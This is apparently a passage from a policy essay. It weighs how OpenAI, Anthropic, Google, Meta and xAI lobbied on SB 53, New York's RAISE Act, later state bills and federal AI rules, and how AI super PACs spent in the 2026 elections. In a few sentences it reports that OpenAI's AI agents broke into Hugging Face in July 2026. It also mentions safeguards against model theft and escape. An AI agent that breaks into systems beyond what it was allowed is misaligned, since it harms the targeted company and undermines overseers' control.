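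In 2025 no federal law existed to replace the state ones, so ending state rules first would have left the public with less protection. OpenAI's request to do so therefore counts against it, and Amodei's opposition to the ten-year ban counts in Anthropic's favor.

### SB 53

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure. On 11 August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked Newsom to have California treat a developer as compliant with state rules of this kind if it signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

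OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it had already committed to working with a federal center that evaluates models. Under its proposal, it could have satisfied California by doing what it already planned. The European code has substantial requirements, but a federal agreement might have had almost none. OpenAI's best argument is that companies shouldn't have to prove the same thing to several governments. The bill partly addressed this concern by letting a state office designate federal laws or guidance that met certain conditions.

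Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after its last amendments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the ways legislators had narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm.

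Anthropic acknowledged that the bill would turn practices it already followed into legal duties. It still wanted the law to require them, because competition could otherwise tempt developers to weaken their safety programs. That was a good reason, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge five months later supports the concern. But the withdrawal also showed how little the law restrained Anthropic, which could still rewrite its policy.

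The endorsement came at a useful time because Newsom had vetoed the previous bill and might have vetoed this one, even though the Senate had passed an earlier version of it 37 to 0. Anthropic was the only frontier developer the committee named among the supporters. It also asked for more detailed reports on tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules, neither of which would have made its work easier.

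GovTech names Meta and OpenAI among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. The Next Web also says that OpenAI opposed the law and supported it only after Newsom signed it. The committee's list of opponents doesn't include OpenAI, but it does include TechNet, a trade association that opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. Tech Policy Press reports that TechNet's members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had therefore endorsed a bill that its own trade association opposed. Its public endorsement made the disagreement clear, but its dues may still have helped fund the opposition.

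Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, as the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. While Governor Kathy Hochul was deciding whether to sign it, Jack Clark of Anthropic publicly criticized it. He said that its definitions were too broad, that 72 hours was too short a deadline for reporting incidents, and that multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations were a real risk to smaller companies.

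Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who co-wrote the bill, answered that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing for a final training run. He added that financial firms already had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and that a short initial report would be enough. Clark's complaint about definitions was an ordinary disagreement about design. His claim about smaller companies was misleading, since few companies of any size spend that much. He also made it at a time when a governor looking for a reason to veto the bill could have used it.

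Hochul signed the law on 19 December, after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's. Some safety advocates thought the changes weakened it considerably, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. In New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the bill's Senate sponsor complained that big technology firms had spent millions on lobbying, but did not say how much each company spent.

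OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. By then their support could hardly affect whether it passed. A critic could better judge what either company did for the act by asking which amendments it requested between June and December.

### The Illinois and California bills of 2026

OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which went further than the California and New York laws by requiring outside audits of developers. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reports that even Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company from the advocacy group Encode, was pleasantly surprised. The endorsement is some of the best evidence in OpenAI's favor, because California's legislators had dropped audits from SB 53 only a year earlier to satisfy the bill's opponents. The evidence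 would be stronger if OpenAI endorsed SB 315 while the vote was still in doubt.

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing and to protect them better against theft and escape. The previous month, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and California's law had not required the company to tell anyone, possibly in part because its definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or other serious harm. If so, OpenAI was asking the state to close a gap that opposition to the bill in 2025 had helped create.

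The new rules would have applied to OpenAI. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that similar safeguards had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also quotes Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, as warning that such requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the rules might still be necessary. SB 53's revenue threshold reduces the danger to start-ups, unless legislators lower the threshold.

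OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, when there was little time to pass anything. Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for mandatory disclosure 18 days earlier. Calvin still welcomed OpenAI's request, because policymakers often don't realize that a model can be dangerous before its release.

Anthropic's most specific work on legislation in 2026 came later, in its October draft for Congress and its submission to California that month. In 2024 it had worried about letting California's attorney general seek court orders before any harm occurred, but the 2026 draft proposed letting a federal official do something similar. Anthropic had also written in 2024 that stricter rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, which makes the change less of a reversal.

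### OpenAI's call of 9 September 2026

Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. He asked Congress to act before it adjourned and said that OpenAI expected to support any law that "materially raises the safety bar". He also endorsed four California bills, on independent assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots, and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and Lehane said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

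Legislators had already passed all four bills. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Newsom had signed two of them the day before. The endorsements could have helped the other two, but the promise about federal law mattered more because Congress had not yet passed anything.

The Senate Commerce Committee was then negotiating a bill with members of both parties. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of these talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. The two companies had reversed positions since 2024, when OpenAI opposed the bill closest to passing and Anthropic gave it qualified support.

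Neither position by itself breached the duty, since a weak bill may do more good or more harm than no bill. Anthropic sent Congress its own draft the next month, as a company that objects to a bill should, but that draft also had weaknesses and Anthropic didn't publish it. Judging OpenAI's support for the talks would require knowing whether it asked senators to strengthen or weaken the bill.

### Money in the 2026 elections

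Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. The totals below come mainly from a syndicated report that NDTV Profit carried soon after the vote. The figures for Leading the Future's donors and its spending against Bores come partly from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

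| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter AI rules | Light national rules that override state laws |
| Total spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress | Backed 17; 10 won | Backed 48; 41 won, with two races still undecided |
| Bores's primary | About $15 million for him | More than $8.1 million against him |
| Donors | Amodei and other advocates of AI safety | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Brockman, $25 million |

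These totals add up to at least $117 million, but Stan cites a tracker that counted only $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Spending on state races explains part of the gap. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. He later endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of their races, compared with 59 percent for Public First's. Its higher win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race in the general election was $4.8 million, on the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. Public First's winners included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law.

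The most important race was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, where Bores was running for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on it, about 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so voters didn't clearly reject regulation. But other legislators could see that writing an AI law might bring millions of dollars in spending against them.

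That threat is a good reason to condemn the campaign against Bores, but it doesn't show that OpenAI paid for the campaign. The donors were Brockman and his wife, and the employees who objected to the campaign also worked for OpenAI. After they protested, Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million.

Brockman's money still matters in judging OpenAI. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, reported in December 2025 that Bores was Leading the Future's first named target. OpenAI praised Bores's law that same month. Brockman is OpenAI's president and signed its policy post in November 2026, so a legislator could reasonably wonder whether he or its lobbyists better represented its views. OpenAI could have reduced that doubt by publicly opposing the campaign against Bores. Altman did say in October that AI money in politics was clearly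 not working, but he was criticizing the results of the spending rather than the campaign itself.

Sledge reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million of his own money. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it go to elections. The condition is better than none, but a gift that pays for a group's research or advertising can free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's gift therefore helped an organization that was trying to influence elections, even if none of the money paid for an election advertisement.

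The two networks had different aims, and the same amount of spending may not have the same effect for each. NDTV Profit notes that blocking or weakening a federal bill is much easier than getting one through both houses and past the president. But the democratic objection to buying influence applies to both networks.

### Google, Meta and xAI

According to ThePrint, Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with concerns about SB 1047. The Verge reports that both welcomed the veto. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group that represents both companies, opposed SB 1047 and later SB 53. Meta also opposed SB 53 directly, and in 2025 it set up its own super PACs to support candidates who favor lighter AI rules.

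Google's best defense is that it has accepted binding rules elsewhere by signing the European code, and that after the veto it offered to work with California and the federal government on safeguards. A critic should ask which safeguards it then proposed. Meta's best defense is that rules holding a developer responsible for every later use of its models could end open-weight releases. That risk is a good reason to seek an amendment for open-weight models, but a much weaker one to oppose a disclosure law like SB 53.

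Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly supported SB 1047 in August 2024, when most of the industry opposed it. That is xAI's best defense, because the bill was strict, was close to passing and would have covered his company. But one statement from two years ago is a thin record for a frontier developer. Musk also put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, several times what the two AI networks spent together, but we can't count that as spending for or against AI rules without knowing what the candidates he supported thought about them.

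### Three mistakes in judging a record

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for stronger guardrails on 30 November 2026, and Grande (2026) reports that they pointed to their companies' recent voluntary pauses. Such statements may count as lobbying in the broad sense, but it is easy to give them too much credit, because a legislator can't vote on a general call for caution. Amodei's essay deserves more credit than most speeches because it described particular powers for the government. It would deserve more still if Anthropic sent legislators bill text containing those powers and opposed attempts to remove them.

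Critics can also give a company too much credit for supporting a bill that is almost certain to pass. Suppose a law would prevent 10 units of harm. An endorsement that raises its chance of passing from 50 to 55 percent prevents 0.5 units on average, while one that raises it from 99 to 99.2 percent prevents only 0.02. The first prevents 25 times as much harm, though the company can describe both in the same words. Critics can make the same mistake when a company requests a rule too late for it to pass, since the company gets praise without much risk of having to obey the rule.

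The opposite mistake is to treat every objection as bad faith. Anthropic's 2024 complaint that auditors' duties were unclear might have been right, and OpenAI's view that federal agencies understand weapons better than California does is plausible. If companies face condemnation for any criticism, they will stop making specific criticisms, and legislators will write worse laws. A better test is whether the company supports the bill once legislators act on its criticism, or finds a new reason to object each time.

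### The best case for Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic can say that it gave qualified support to SB 1047 and full support to SB 53 while a veto was still possible, and that it opposed the ten-year ban on state laws. Supporting SB 53 also hurt it politically, since Sacks was publicly accusing it of regulatory capture by the following month. It usually named the provisions it disliked and became more supportive of a bill when legislators changed them.

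Anthropic often asked for rules to be weakened before it supported them, and the laws it supported required little that it wasn't already doing. Its criticism of the RAISE Act was partly misleading and came at a bad time. These are real faults, but none shows that it tried to prevent binding rules altogether. Anthropic has probably done its part so far in helping to protect people from its rivals, but it owes more than this to anyone its own models endanger.

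OpenAI can say that it has wanted federal rules since at least 2024 and that it changed its mind about state laws when the evidence changed. In July 2026 its agents broke into another company, and within two months it asked for monitoring, disclosure and mandatory national standards. Lehane openly admitted that OpenAI had not supported some of the same bills earlier. People who want companies to respond to evidence should not punish them for doing so.

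This defense is much stronger for 2026 than for 2024 and 2025. In 2024, OpenAI opposed a binding state bill and supported federal bills that would have required little of it. In 2025, it asked to be exempt from state laws before any federal law existed, and then to be allowed to satisfy California's requirements through commitments it had already made. Any one of these positions could be a reasonable disagreement about how to design regulation, but together they look more like a breach, because OpenAI kept opposing rules that would have bound it without putting comparable effort into a binding alternative.

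OpenAI's support for audits in Illinois and for national rules has begun to repair that record. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, OpenAI will have a chance to show it meant what it said in September. If a strong bill nears a vote, the most useful evidence will be which amendments OpenAI requests in private and whether it still supports the bill if senators refuse them.
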